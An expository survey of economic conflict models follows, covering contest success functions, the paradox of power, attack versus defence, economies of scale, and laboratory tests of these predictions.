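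Chand (2010), in *From Predation to Production Post-conflict*, derives a collapse into amorphy, but defines the word differently from Hirshleifer. In Chand's model, people choose between banditry and farming, and farmers divide their time between producing food and guarding it. When people act separately, half become bandits and the farmers spend half their time on guard, so output is a quarter of what it would be in peace. When bandits and farmers each act as a group, everyone becomes a bandit and output falls to zero. Chand calls this amorphy, whereas in Hirshleifer's amorphy people still gather resources but do not defend them.

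The derivation of the collapse also contains a mistake. Chand sets guarding and banditry both equal to p and has the bandits maximise an income proportional to (1−p)². That income is largest when p is 0 and smallest when p is 1, but Chand takes p = 1 as the solution. The model therefore gives no reason to expect organised groups to drive output to zero.

### Territorial animals

Animals suit the income condition better than states do, because their minimum is physical and because breeding produces new entrants every year. Suppose a wood holds hundreds of birds. With so many contenders, the fighting share is close to m, and the condition becomes a minimum size for a territory:

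R/N ≥ y/(1−m), approximately

At m = 0.5, a territory must yield twice what its owner needs to live on, because defence uses up half the yield. At m = 0.1, it must yield only 11 per cent more than the owner needs to live on. A biologist could compare the food on a territory with the energy its owner spends on living and on defence.

The model also implies that richer woods hold more territories, and that some birds have no territory and wait for a vacancy. The second prediction has some support, because when ornithologists have removed territory owners from a wood, other birds have often taken their place within days. This shows that the owners were keeping others out, but not that they would have starved on smaller territories. They may have wanted a reserve for bad weather or room to raise young, in which case their number stops growing before income falls to the viability minimum.

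The equation also assumes that every bird contests all the land, but birds fight mainly their neighbours. A bird with four neighbours may fight about as hard as one of five contenders, however large the wood is. This makes little difference at m = 0.5, where the fighting share is 44 per cent with five contenders and approaches 50 per cent with hundreds.

### Why the very poor may not arm

In the model of contested land, the share of resources that contenders spend on fighting depends on m and N but not on R, so it is the same on a barren hillside as in a rich valley. Neary (1997), in *Equilibrium Structure in an Economic Model of Conflict*, found instead that nobody arms when total wealth is very low.

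In Neary's model, as in Skaperdas's guns-and-butter model, two players fight over their combined output, but in Neary's one player may start out richer than the other. Total wealth and its initial distribution determine which of four types of equilibrium occurs.

| Equilibrium | Richer player | Poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Communal | does not arm | does not arm |
| Suzerainty | arms | does not arm |
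| Hobbesian | arms | arms |
| Banditry | arms | spends everything on arms |

Caruso compares suzerainty to the relation between an imperial centre and its colonies, and cites the European great powers as an example of the Hobbesian type. Suzerainty disappears if output rises in strict proportion to the resources put in. Banditry does not arise with the two production functions economists use most, Cobb-Douglas and CES.

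The communal equilibrium occurs when there is so little output to seize that arms use up more resources than they capture. This requires the gain from a first gun to be limited. Hirshleifer pointed out that the ratio form rules this out, because one gun takes everything from an unarmed rival.

The difference form with k = 0.04 shows how wealth matters in a contest over combined output. If neither side is armed, a unit of guns raises a side's share by about one percentage point but reduces combined output by one unit of butter, half of which that side would have received. With a total wealth of 40, the extra share is worth only 0.4 units, less than the half unit lost, so neither side arms and each gets 20. With a total wealth of 100, the extra share is worth a full unit, so both arm. If they are equally wealthy, each spends 25 on guns and gets 25 units of butter, and at a total wealth of 200,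 each spends 75 on guns and still gets only 25. Above a total wealth of 50, all additional wealth goes into guns.

Peace among the poor also depends on who owns the output. In Neary's communal equilibrium, the players split it evenly, whatever each started with. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) study an unarmed peace in which each player keeps its own output. Suppose one player holds 30 of the total wealth of 40 and the other holds 10. If the poorer player turned all its wealth into guns while the richer stayed unarmed, it would get about 18 units. It would therefore gain by arming if each player kept its own output, which would leave it with 10, but not if they split the output evenly, which would give it 20.

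Neary's result contradicts the idea that scarcity makes people fight more, but players still need the viability minimum to survive. If two unarmed players split 15 units evenly, each gets 7.5, and if each needs 10, both starve. They would then have a reason to fight, because a fight that used up little of the total could leave the winner with enough to live on. The calculation behind the communal equilibrium assumes that players value every unit of income equally, which is reasonable if they can survive on half the output but not if they would starve on it.

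## The cost of fighting and the position of weaker contenders

The calculations so far assume that every contender can turn one unit of resources into one unit of force. In reality, some contenders need more resources than others to produce the same force. A city that has to hire soldiers, for example, pays more for each of them than a clan whose members bring their own weapons. "The cost of fighting" can mean the resources needed for each unit of force, the production a contender gives up by arming, or the destruction that war causes, and each of these affects weaker contenders differently.

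### The price of force

Let c1 and c2 be the prices that two contenders pay for a unit of force, so that the first fields F1 = f1R1/c1. When they fight over land, the steady state becomes

R1/R2 = (f1c2 / f2c1)^(m/(1−m))

Doubling the price of fighting for both contenders does not change how much they waste on it. The two increases cancel, and the fighting share, f = m(N−1)/(N−m), does not contain the price. With m = 0.5 and 100 units of land in all, each contender still holds 50, devotes 16.7 to fighting and earns 33.3, but fields half as many soldiers.

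This result depends on the ratio form. Under the difference form, smaller forces make a contest less decisive. In the earlier example with a combined force of 100 and k at 0.04, a small lead grew. If the price of force rises fourfold and the contenders spend the same amount as before, their combined force falls to 25, the equivalent m falls from 2 to 0.5, and the even division becomes stable.

Unequal prices matter under the ratio form too. Suppose the second contender pays twice as much as the first. If both devoted the same share of their resources to fighting, the first would end with twice the second's land at m = 0.5 and 512 times as much at m = 0.9. But they will not choose the same share, because a contender with little land has more left to win. For the first contender, lost production balances gained land when

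f1/(1−f1) = [m/(1−m)] × p2

where p2 is the rival's share of the land. The same rule holds for the second contender with p1 in place of p2. Solving these two conditions together with the steady state gives the following results for 100 units of land.

| Decisiveness (m) | Land, cheap force / dear force | Fighting shares | Incomes | Income of each at equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 / 40 | 28% / 38% | 43.1 / 24.8 | 33.3 |
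| 2/3 | 66 / 34 | 40% / 57% | 39.8 / 14.4 | 25.0 |
| 0.8 | 75 / 25 | 50% / 75% | 37.9 / 6.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 87 / 13 | 55% / 89% | 39.4 / 1.5 | 9.1 |

The disadvantaged contender keeps far more land by fighting harder. At m = 0.9, it holds 13 per cent instead of a fifth of 1 per cent. But the extra fighting reduces its income, leaving it almost nothing to live on at m = 0.9. The contender with the lower cost of fighting can put less effort into it, so the two together waste less than contenders with equal costs would. Their combined income at m = 0.9 is 40.9, compared with 18.2 when costs are equal.

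The income condition therefore becomes harder to meet. If each contender needs 10 units of income to survive, two that use the same resources per unit of fighting effort can coexist up to m = 0.89. If one needs twice as many resources per unit as the other, its income falls below the minimum at about m = 0.74. Between those two values, this difference is enough to leave the other contender in sole possession, even though a lead in land would not grow by itself.

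### The production given up

A farmer who stands guard loses a day's harvest, and a better farmer loses more. In the guns-and-butter model, where two countries pool their output and divide it by force, this puts the better producer at a disadvantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if a unit of resources yields β1 units of butter in one country and β2 in the other, the countries arm in the ratio

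G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m+1))

so the less productive country has more guns.

In the earlier example, two equal countries have 100 units of resources each and m = 1, and each spends 50 on guns and gets 50 of butter. If the first country's productivity doubles, it cuts its guns to 44, because each gun now means giving up two units of butter. The second country raises its guns to 62, because there is more butter to take. Total butter rises from 100 to 150. The first country gets 62 of it and the second gets 88, so most of the gain goes to the country without the better technology.

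The innovator is still better off than before in this example. But Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez (2003) on the dynamic incentive to innovate, in which a country can lose by adopting a superior technology even when it costs nothing. In another model that Skaperdas published in 1992, the imbalance can become so great that only one side arms. According to Caruso, the less productive side is the one that arms, and this happens when fighting is not very effective and the two sides differ enough in productivity.

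Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, since productive states have often been powerful too. One reason is that the example makes the first country better at producing butter but not guns. If its doubled productivity extended to weapons, it would in effect have 200 units of resources instead of 100. Each country would then produce 75 units of guns and receive 75 units of butter, and the first country would no longer fall behind. Industrial states usually do apply their productive skill to weapons. The result fits better where wealth comes from irrigation or trade, which add little to a population's ability to fight.

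Whether low productivity gives a contender more reason to arm also depends on what the parties fight over. In the contest over land, each contender keeps what it grows, so doubling its productivity doubles its income from every possible choice without changing which choice is best. At m = 0.5, both contenders hold 50 units of land and put a third of it into fighting, but the more productive one earns 66.7 and the other earns 33.3. Low productivity here makes a contender more likely to fall below the minimum income but gives it no extra reason to arm.

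A general rise in productivity has no effect on arming in either contest. In the guns-and-butter model, if both countries double their output per unit, each gives up twice as much butter to arm, but its guns also capture twice as much. Hirshleifer made this point in 1991. Bruner and Oxoby tested it in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?* (2008) with pairs of subjects who divided an endowment between investing, defending their investment, attacking their partner's and keeping the money. Raising the return on investment from three to five times the sum invested did not reduce what the subjects spent on attack and defence.

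### Destruction

Most models add the damage done by war as a fixed number. In Skaperdas's version, a given fraction of the butter survives a war and the winner takes it. If war is certain, a fixed loss of this kind has no influence on arming, because it reduces the return on every choice in the same proportion. With 100 units of resources each and m = 1, two countries still spend 50 on guns. If a third of the butter burns, each ends up with 33 instead of 50. (If they can avoid the war, the loss also gives them a reason to settle.)

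Unlike the price of force, destruction lowers everyone's income even when it affects all contenders equally. If fighting over land destroys a fifth of each year's production, land that could otherwise support five contenders at m = 0.5 and a minimum income of 10 supports only four. Damage to the land itself is worse because it accumulates. Five contenders who start with incomes of 11.1 each and lose 5 per cent of the land in every round fall below the minimum in the third round.

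A fixed loss is convenient, but it implausibly implies that an army of ten does as much damage as an army of ten thousand. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises earlier models for this, except for a 2013 paper by Chang and Luo. Suppose instead, in the same two-country example, that every unit of guns on either side destroys half a per cent of the butter. Each country now spends 33 on guns instead of 50, since its own weapons destroy part of what it hopes to win. A third of the butter is lost, as before, but each country gets 44 instead of 33. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) likewise finds that contenders arm less for a fight than to back up their demands in a settlement.

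A loser may also destroy things on purpose, as when a retreating army burns its own fields. In an experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, the possibility of such destruction could reduce players' efforts at appropriation and leave more for everyone. A prize that the loser can spoil is worth less to the winner, which gives the weaker side a little protection.

### The paradox of power

In the contest over land, a contender that needs more resources to produce the same force partly makes up for this by fighting harder. In 1991, Hirshleifer found a more striking version of this effect, which he called the paradox of power. Poorer contenders put relatively more of their resources into conflict, so they end up closer in wealth to their richer rivals than they started.

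In the guns-and-butter model with m = 1 and equal productivity, each country's spending on guns is

G1 = G2 = (R1 + R2)/4

The two countries spend the same amount on guns, however their total resources are divided between them. When their forces are equal, one more gun would win either country the same additional share of the same pool of butter. To make it, either country would give up one unit of butter, of which it would have received half. This calculation does not depend on a country's own wealth, so a country with 120 units of resources and one with 80 both spend 50 on guns. That is 62.5 per cent of the poorer country's resources but only 42 per cent of the richer country's. The richer country then contributes 70 units of butter to the pool and the poorer one 30, and they divide it evenly.

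This works only while the poorer country has the 50 units of resources it needs for guns. The two countries have 200 units combined, so the richer can have at most 150, three times as much. The next table includes cases beyond that ratio.

| Endowments, richer / poorer | Spent on guns | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 120 / 80 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 150 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
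| 160 / 40 | 49 / 40 | 61 / 49 |
| 180 / 20 | 43 / 20 | 93 / 43 |

The strong form of the paradox, in which incomes are equal although endowments are not, holds in the first three rows (trivially in the first). The weak form, in which the richer country earns more but the gap is narrower than at the start, holds in the last two. Once the poorer country spends everything it has on guns, the ratio of incomes is √(1+ρ) − 1, where ρ is the ratio of endowments. A ninefold advantage in endowment thus becomes a little over twofold in income. The poorer country produces nothing and lives off its neighbour, a position Neary called banditry.

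Higher decisiveness (m) weakens the paradox because both countries want more guns, so the poorer one reaches its limit sooner. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition implies that the strong form holds up to an endowment ratio of (m+2)/m, which is 5 at m = 0.5, 3 at m = 1 and 1.5 at m = 4. Above that ratio, a high m can reverse the effect. With endowments of 150 and 50 at m = 4, the poorer country spends all 50 on guns and the richer spends 69. Their incomes are 17 and 64, so the richer country's threefold advantage in endowment becomes a 3.7-fold advantage in income.

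The equality in the strong form also holds only if output is a simple sum of what the two sides produce and both sides are indifferent to risk. Skaperdas notes that if they produce different goods that are more useful together, or if they dislike risk, a country with more resources will usually have more power as well. The general tendency for poor contenders to fight harder is more likely to hold under such changes than the exact equality is.

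### Why leads can shrink in one contest and grow in the other

At m = 1 the poor catch up in the guns-and-butter model, but in the contest over land m = 1 is already too high for stability. The results differ because the loser in Hirshleifer's 1995 model gives up part of its resource base, while endowments in the guns-and-butter model are safe. A country that gets only a tenth of the butter this year still has the same labour and land next year.

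Poorer contenders can fight harder in the contest over land too, but above the threshold this can make up for only a limited shortage of land. Suppose m is 1.2 and the leader spends half its resources on fighting. A rival with half the leader's land can hold its position by spending 56 per cent of its own resources. With a tenth of the leader's land it must spend 73 per cent, and with a sixty-fourth it must spend everything. With less land than that, no effort is enough, and a contender that has to live on its income will give way while it still has much more land.

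In an intermediate case, the parties fight over butter, but each must then use the butter it receives as its endowment for the next round, and neither looks beyond the current round. At m = 1, any gap of up to 3 to 1 disappears at once. At m = 4, a gap of 2 to 1 closes within four rounds, while a gap of 3 to 1 widens to 3.7 to 1 and then 4.9 to 1. So the same system can produce either the paradox of power or runaway growth, depending on the size of the initial gap.

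This limits what one can infer from cases in which the weak have done well. Hirshleifer's example was Vietnam, where a small country fought a much larger one to a standstill. The war did not threaten the resource base of the United States, and defeat hardly reduced American strength in later conflicts. The war illustrates the paradox of power, but it is not evidence that anarchy would be stable if contenders could lose everything.

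### The paradox in the laboratory

Hirshleifer tested the paradox with two experimental economists in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith 1998). They ran 24 experimental sessions with 279 subjects. Each subject split an endowment between production and fighting, and the two members of a pair then shared their combined output according to the ratio form. The 12 treatments varied the endowments from equal to very unequal, set m at either 1 or 4, and either kept the same pairs throughout or formed new ones in every round.

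Subjects fought more when m was 4 than when it was 1. Abbink's survey, *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, concludes that the paradox appeared in the treatments where the theory predicted it and not in the others. *The Paradox of Power*, a later summary by the same team (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), describes the exception similarly, saying that the richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough.

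The amounts subjects devoted to fighting matched the theory less closely than the overall pattern did. Subjects generally fought somewhat less than the Nash equilibrium predicts, but stayed much closer to it than to the cooperative outcome with minimal fighting. The gap was larger when partners stayed together, and larger in the sixteenth round than over the whole session. When one partner departed from equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Durham and colleagues took this to mean that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

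Poorer subjects rarely spent their whole endowment on fighting when the theory predicted they would. Abbink points out that this is weak evidence against the theory, because someone who is predicted to spend everything can err only by spending too little. But when poor subjects keep some of their endowment for production, the levelling effect is smaller than the model predicts.

Later experimenters have mostly changed the game instead of repeating it. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, also varied endowments and the contest success function, but let the parties bargain before they fought. Most of their subjects spent more than they should have on preparing for the talks to fail, and many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. Lacomba and colleagues let the same players meet repeatedly and found that some groups stopped fighting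 altogether, often after fighting a good deal at the start.

Whether people arm too much or too little seems to depend on the details of the game. In contests over a fixed outside prize they usually spend too much, and Abbink mentions spite as a possible reason. The experiments support the direction of the model's predictions, such as more fighting at a higher m, better than the predicted quantities. None of them settles whether an anarchy is stable in Hirshleifer's 1995 sense. Subjects would have to fight over the endowments themselves, and in the game that Durham and colleagues used, they fought only over output.

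### Separating attack from defence

In the models above, contenders use the same guns to take property and to protect it. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, instead let contenders buy offensive weapons, which are useful only for taking property, or fortifications, which are useful only for protecting it. Property can then be completely secure in equilibrium, with nobody buying offensive weapons.

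A simple version has one defender, who moves first, and one attacker. The defender spends h on walls and produces B with the rest. The attacker then spends a on weapons, and the defender keeps the fraction

h / (h + θa)

of what it produced. The parameter θ (theta) is the effectiveness of attack relative to defence. The attacker's first unit of weapons captures about θB/h units of output and costs one unit of its own production, so attack does not pay if

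h ≥ θB

Suppose the defender has 100 units and θ is 0.5. If the defender puts 33 into walls, it produces 67, the attacker does not attack, and the defender keeps all 67. If it puts only 20 into walls, it produces 80, but the attacker now puts 17 into weapons and takes 23, which leaves the defender with 57. Full protection is the better choice, and in this version it remains so as long as θ is at most 1. When θ is 4, full protection would take 80 of the 100 units and leave the defender with 20. The defender then does better to put 50 into walls and lose half its output, which leaves it with 25.

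The condition for security does not include the attacker's wealth. Each further unit of weapons captures less than the one before, so if the first is not worth buying, a rich attacker has no more reason than a poor one to buy a large arsenal. This leaves a weak contender better off than the paradox of power does, because it does not have to match its rival's spending. But walls take a lot of resources even when nobody attacks them. At θ = 1 they take half of what the defender has, and the rest may be too little to live on. Walls must also be thicker around land than around a harvest, because an attacker who captures a field gains its future harvests as well.

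Carter and Anderton (2001) tested a game of this kind, in which only the defender's output was open to attack. In their version, the theory predicts no predation at the lowest of the three values of θ they chose, an attacker who spends everything on weapons at the middle value, and some production and some predation at the highest. Abbink reports that more than half of all observations matched the prediction exactly, rising to over two-thirds in the final periods. Attackers made the best reply to the defence they faced in 86 per cent of cases. Defenders, who had to anticipate the attack, made the best choice in 65 per cent. Anderton (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, reported that play moved towards the predicted outcomes mostly in the first several of eight periods.

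Security in this model requires the attacker to see the defender's walls before deciding whether to attack. If both sides choose at the same time, a defender who expects no attack will build no walls, which makes attacking worthwhile. Bruner and Oxoby's subjects chose simultaneously, and the equilibrium of their game includes attacks even when defence is four times as effective as offence, with each side spending about 14 per cent of its endowment on defence and the same on attack. If they had been able to build first, spending 20 per cent of their endowment on walls would have stopped all attacks. In the experiment, making defence more effective reduced spending on attack but did not change spending on defence, and nearly all the money saved went into investment.

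Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, compared the two situations. In each of 30 rounds, ten subjects chose to be producers or predators, and the producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. With θ set at 3.4, the theory predicts that about 77 per cent of the subjects become predators and that producers spend 77 per cent of their time on defence. In other sessions, an eleventh subject announced a level of defence that bound all producers before the others chose their roles. The best level to announce is only slightly above 77 per cent, but because it is fixed in advance, nobody gains by becoming a predator. A producer's predicted income is then more than four times as high as in the sessions without an announcement.

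Subjects without this agent came close to the predicted anarchy but had trouble settling into it. Producers often spent too little on defence, which drew more subjects into predation, and in a few rounds of one session everyone was a predator and nobody produced anything. Groups with the agent reached the predation-free outcome quickly and consistently. Several agents tried to lower the defence requirement so that people could produce more, but they had little success because predation becomes worthwhile again as soon as the requirement drops below the deterrent level.

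## Economies of scale in fighting and in production

In the contest over land, a contender that doubles its spending on weapons has so far doubled its force. In reality it may get more or less than that. A gun foundry costs much the same to build whether it casts ten guns or a hundred, which favours a large contender. Long supply lines work against it. A second exponent, s, represents both possibilities:

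F = (fR)^s

Fighting has economies of scale if s is above 1 and diseconomies if s is below 1. Doubling the resources spent on fighting multiplies force by 2.46 at s = 1.3 and by 1.74 at s = 0.8.

The exponent s measures how much force a given quantity of resources yields. Decisiveness, m, measures how much advantage a lead in force gives once the armies exist. Mass production of guns raises s, while open ground on which numbers count for more raises m.

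### The combined condition

Putting the new expression for force into the ratio form gives

new R1/R2 = (F1/F2)^m = (f1R1 / f2R2)^(ms)

This is the earlier equation with m × s in place of m, so when the contenders have equal fighting shares, a lead in land shrinks only if m × s is below 1.

Economies of scale can destabilise an anarchy that decisiveness alone would leave stable. At m = 0.8 and s = 1.3 the product is 1.04, so a lead grows slowly, taking about 51 rounds to go from 10 per cent to 2 to 1. Diseconomies can do the opposite. At m = 1.2 and s = 0.8 the product is 0.96, and a lead of 4 to 1 falls to 2 to 1 in 17 rounds.

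The formulas for the fighting share and income also hold with m × s in place of m. The table applies them to 100 units of land at m = 0.5. Its last column shows how many contenders can survive if each needs an income of 10.

| s | m × s | Fighting share, two contenders | Income of each | Largest number at y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 25% | 37.5 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 33% | 33.3 | 5 |
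| 1.3 | 0.65 | 48% | 25.9 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 67% | 16.7 | 2 |

Economies of scale make an anarchy poorer well before they make it unstable, because each contender has more to gain from a larger army.

A historian who compares victories with troop numbers is estimating m, but one who uses populations or tax revenues instead is estimating m × s, which is closer to what the stability condition requires.

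### What holds back a large contender

Distance lowers s. If a contender's land is roughly circular and its army fights at the border, quadrupling the land doubles the distance from the centre to the border. If transport makes up a fraction t of the cost of force at the border, and its cost rises in proportion to distance, s is 1 − t/2. It is 0.8 when t is 0.4, and falls towards 0.5 as the territory grows and transport takes up more of the budget. Mountains and seas also lower s, while railways reduce the effect.

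Communication is another limit. If each officer directs five subordinates, an army five times as large needs one more level of command. If each level reduces the army's effectiveness by 10 per cent through delays and misunderstood orders, s is 0.93. With a 30 per cent reduction, it is 0.78. At m = 1.2, an anarchy would be stable if each level reduced effectiveness by more than about 24 per cent.

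A conqueror also has to control what it has taken. Suppose two contenders start with 50 units of land each, and 60 per cent of the force that conquered land could support must stay there as a garrison. A contender that takes 5 units gains only as much usable force as 2 units of its own land would support, while its rival loses the full 5. Near an even division, this is equivalent to s = 0.7, so a small lead shrinks even at m = 1.2. But a contender that acquired more than about 84 per cent of the land would still take the rest. This protection against domination also disappears if the conquered population comes to accept its new ruler and the garrisons can leave.

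The value of s may change with size. A small contender gains a lot from its first foundry or its first professional officers, while a very large one that grows further mainly lengthens its supply lines. Suppose m is 0.9, and s is 1.3 for contenders with less than 20 units of land and 0.8 for larger ones. Ten contenders with 10 units each are then unstable because m × s is 1.17, which is above 1, but four with 25 units each are stable because m × s is 0.72. Consolidation among small contenders can therefore stop before one rules the others.

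### Scale in production

Larger economies may also produce more from each unit of land. If E = (1 − f)R is the land that a contender has left for production, its output is

Y = E^h

and there are economies of scale in production if h is above 1.

When all contenders choose their fighting shares at the same time, h does not affect their choices, because the share that leaves a contender with the most land for production also gives it the most output at any value of h. For example, with four contenders and m = 0.5, each spends 43 per cent of its resources on fighting whether h is 1 or 1.2.

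But h does affect what contenders could gain by uniting. If N equal contenders merge their productive land, output rises by a factor of N^(h−1), which is 1.32 for four contenders at h = 1.2. On 100 units of land at m = 0.5, the four produce 97 units of output separately. A union that kept the same number of soldiers would produce 128, and one that also disarmed would produce 251, so most of the possible gain comes from ending the fighting.

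Economies of scale in production give contenders a motive to unite but do not help any of them conquer the others. In this model, contenders turn land directly into force, so one with twice its rival's land may produce far more than twice as much, but the extra output does not add to its force.

This separation depends on how contenders pay for their armies. If they put all their land into production and hire soldiers with part of the output, force is proportional to R^h, and stability requires m × h to be below 1. At m = 0.9 and h = 1.2 the product is 1.08, so the larger contender's lead grows. Economies of scale in production are therefore more destabilizing among states that buy their armies with tax revenue than among clans whose members leave the fields to fight.

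Economies of scale in production also make the income condition harder for small contenders to meet. At h = 1.2, a contender that loses half its productive land loses 56 per cent of its output.

In the guns-and-butter model, where two countries fight over their combined output, h does change the fighting share, which becomes m/(m + h) for equal countries. At m = 1, raising h from 1 to 1.2 lowers the share from 50 to 45 per cent, because moving a unit of resources from butter to guns now reduces butter output by more.

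### When the size of the gap decides

Under the ratio form, 10 soldiers against 5 have the same advantage as 10,000 against 5,000. The difference form instead depends on the gap in numbers, which is 5 soldiers in the first case and 5,000 in the second, so scale can matter even when s is 1.

Hirshleifer argued that surrender, which the difference form allows, can be sensible even if nothing will appease the aggressor. A victor has to find the spoils and carry them off. This takes effort even when nobody resists, so the loser usually keeps something.

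For a contest over land with two contenders and a common, fixed fighting share f, the combined force is fR. The even division behaves like a ratio contest with m equal to half of k times the combined force, as shown earlier, so it is stable only if

k × f × R < 2

Growth in total resources can thus end a balance even if it benefits both sides equally at first. The table shows where the division settles after a small disturbance when k = 0.1 and f = 0.3.

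| Total resources (R) | k × f × R | Division of land | Land of the weaker | Income of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 50 to 50 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 70 | 2.1 | 69 to 31 | 22 | 15.4 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 83 to 17 | 14 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 93 to 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 150 | 4.5 | 99 to 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

The balance ends when total resources pass 67 units. Beyond that point, the weaker contender loses land in absolute terms as the total grows. If it needs an income of 10, it can survive when the two contenders share 50 units but not when they share 80.

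With N contenders, one extra unit of land gives its owner f extra units of force, which win kfR/N extra units of land in the next round. The even division is stable if this gain is below 1, so the limit on kfR rises from 2 to N. In the example above, four contenders on 100 units would keep an even division. If two of them died out, the remaining two would have larger armies, and the balance between them would end.

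These results hold only if k stays constant as armies grow, which is doubtful. A gap of ten soldiers may decide a skirmish but hardly matters between armies of 10,000. If k halved whenever total resources doubled, growth would not affect stability. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, notes that several economists have proposed modified forms because the difference form responds badly to changes in scale.

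No simple modification avoids the problem. Ewerhart proves that a smooth contest success function that treats both sides alike and depends only on the ratio of forces cannot have its steepest point exactly at equal forces. One has to give up either the independence from scale or the property that Hirshleifer thought military experience supported. (Two other economists, José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm, managed to preserve both by giving up smoothness.)

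### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Under the difference form, each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two armies' sizes, so an extra soldier raises either side's chance by the same amount. If one side values the prize more, that soldier cannot be exactly worth his cost to both. So with a constant cost per soldier, there is no equilibrium in which two sides with different valuations each field a definite army. In his 1989 analysis, Hirshleifer knew that at least one side would have to randomise when the valuations were too close for one side to submit, but he did not work out how.

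Ewerhart completed the analysis for two sides and found that there is always exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. The forms depend on which side is "stronger", meaning the one with the higher valuation after adjusting for the cost and quality of its weapons. In peace, neither side arms. In submission, only the stronger side arms. In insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force, while the weaker side is usually inactive and sometimes attacks with a larger force. In war, which Ewerhart also calls mutual raids, both sides vary their forces unpredictably.

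Peace requires both valuations to be at most 4/k, or 100 if k is 0.04. The next table gives an example of each form.

| Valuations, stronger / weaker | Equilibrium | Force of the stronger | Force of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 75 | Peace | 0 | 0 |
| 400 / 100 | Submission | 66 | 0 |
| 400 / 150 | Insurgency | 79 | 0 (81% of the time) or 112 (19%) |
| 400 / 200 | War | varies | varies |

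In the third row, the weaker side wins 79 per cent of the contests in which it attacks. The stronger side could prevent this with a larger army, but the attacks are too rare to make that worthwhile. The stronger side would have to value the prize at about 650 before it kept an army large enough to make the weaker side give up altogether.

Better weapons affect a side's behavior in the same way as a more valuable prize. A side that gets twice the fighting power from each unit of effort, or whose effort costs half as much, behaves as if it valued the prize twice as much. Suppose both sides value the prize at 75 and are at peace. If new weapons double the fighting power of both, their adjusted valuations rise to 150 and they go to war. They fight even though they are equally strong, because peace depends on whether arming is worth its cost. If only one side gets the new weapons, the other submits.

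Cheaper weapons for the weaker side can turn submission into insurgency and then war. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade as a possible example because it made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. A large enough advantage can also end a war by forcing the other side to submit, and Ewerhart mentions the atomic bomb in this context. He had much more trouble finding a conflict that ended peacefully because of better weapons. A greater role for luck (a lower k) can turn war into peace.

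The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since nobody measured the valuations or k. The insurgency result also depends on how luck is distributed. In a version by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, where all amounts of luck within a certain range are equally likely, insurgency occurs only at one exact valuation for the weaker side. If the distribution is bell-shaped, it occurs over a range of valuations.

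When there are many contenders and luck plays little part, most of them may drop out. According to *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025), each contender in such a contest either sometimes spends close to the second-highest valuation of the prize or always spends nothing. Those with valuations below the second-highest always spend nothing. Even among contenders with identical valuations, some can be active while others spend nothing.

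All of this concerns a prize from outside that the sides do not use to rearm, so submission does not amount to hegemony.

### Concentration of power in large groups

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) shows in a model that power can become concentrated even when winners cannot use conquered land to build larger armies. Families compete over many generations for political power, which can consist of weapons, connections or money for lobbying. Each generation inherits a stock of power that decays unless maintained, decides how much to add, and competes for a prize of fixed size. It consumes whatever it wins, so victory does not make its descendants stronger.

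The first main assumption is the difference form, with a parameter λ (lambda) in place of k. The second is convex adjustment costs, meaning that adding power quickly costs disproportionately more than adding it slowly. For example, building two units in a year costs more than twice as much as building one.

If a family's chance of winning is p, a little more power raises that chance at the rate

λ × p × (1 − p)

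A small addition to a family's power brings the largest gain when p is one half. Two close rivals therefore both have good reason to keep building, but building fast enough to leave the other behind would take too many resources. A family that is far behind gains little from a small addition, and catching up quickly would take too many resources, so it lets its power decay. The resources needed to build quickly thus protect the leader, whereas diseconomies of scale protect the weaker side in the contest over land.

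Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable. In an equal society, all families hold the maximum power, or none holds any. In an oligarchy, several hold the maximum and the rest hold nothing. In a dictatorship, only one family holds power. The starting distribution determines which of the possible outcomes a society reaches. With three families, for instance, two that start close together and well ahead of the third can become joint oligarchs.

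#### Population size

The main proposition is that equality at the maximum level of power becomes unstable once the population passes a certain size. With N equal families, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the marginal benefit of power is λ(N−1)/N². Equality is stable only if this exceeds c, the marginal cost of maintaining power. If λ is 4 and c is 0.3, the marginal benefit is 1.00 with two families, 0.31 with twelve and 0.28 with thirteen, so equality can last among twelve families but not thirteen.

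Papazyan also argues that when the upper limit on power is very high, dictatorships and sufficiently small oligarchies can remain stable however large the population becomes, while larger oligarchies cannot. Papazyan offers this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people end up controlling any large organisation.

Papazyan's formula for the largest stable oligarchy appears to be wrong. It gives a limit of 26 oligarchs in the example above, but each of 26 equal oligarchs would gain only 0.15 from a little more power, which is less than the cost of 0.3. By the model's own stability condition, the limit is again twelve. The conclusion that only small oligarchies last still holds.

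A dictator's power also rises with population, because each powerless family has a small chance of winning and these chances add up. If c stays at 0.3 for any amount of power, the dictator holds 1.15 units in a population of 10 and 1.75 in a population of 100, and wins 92 per cent of the time in both. The dictatorship is stable as long as a powerless family would have to give up more for its first small addition to power than the tiny increase in its chances is worth.

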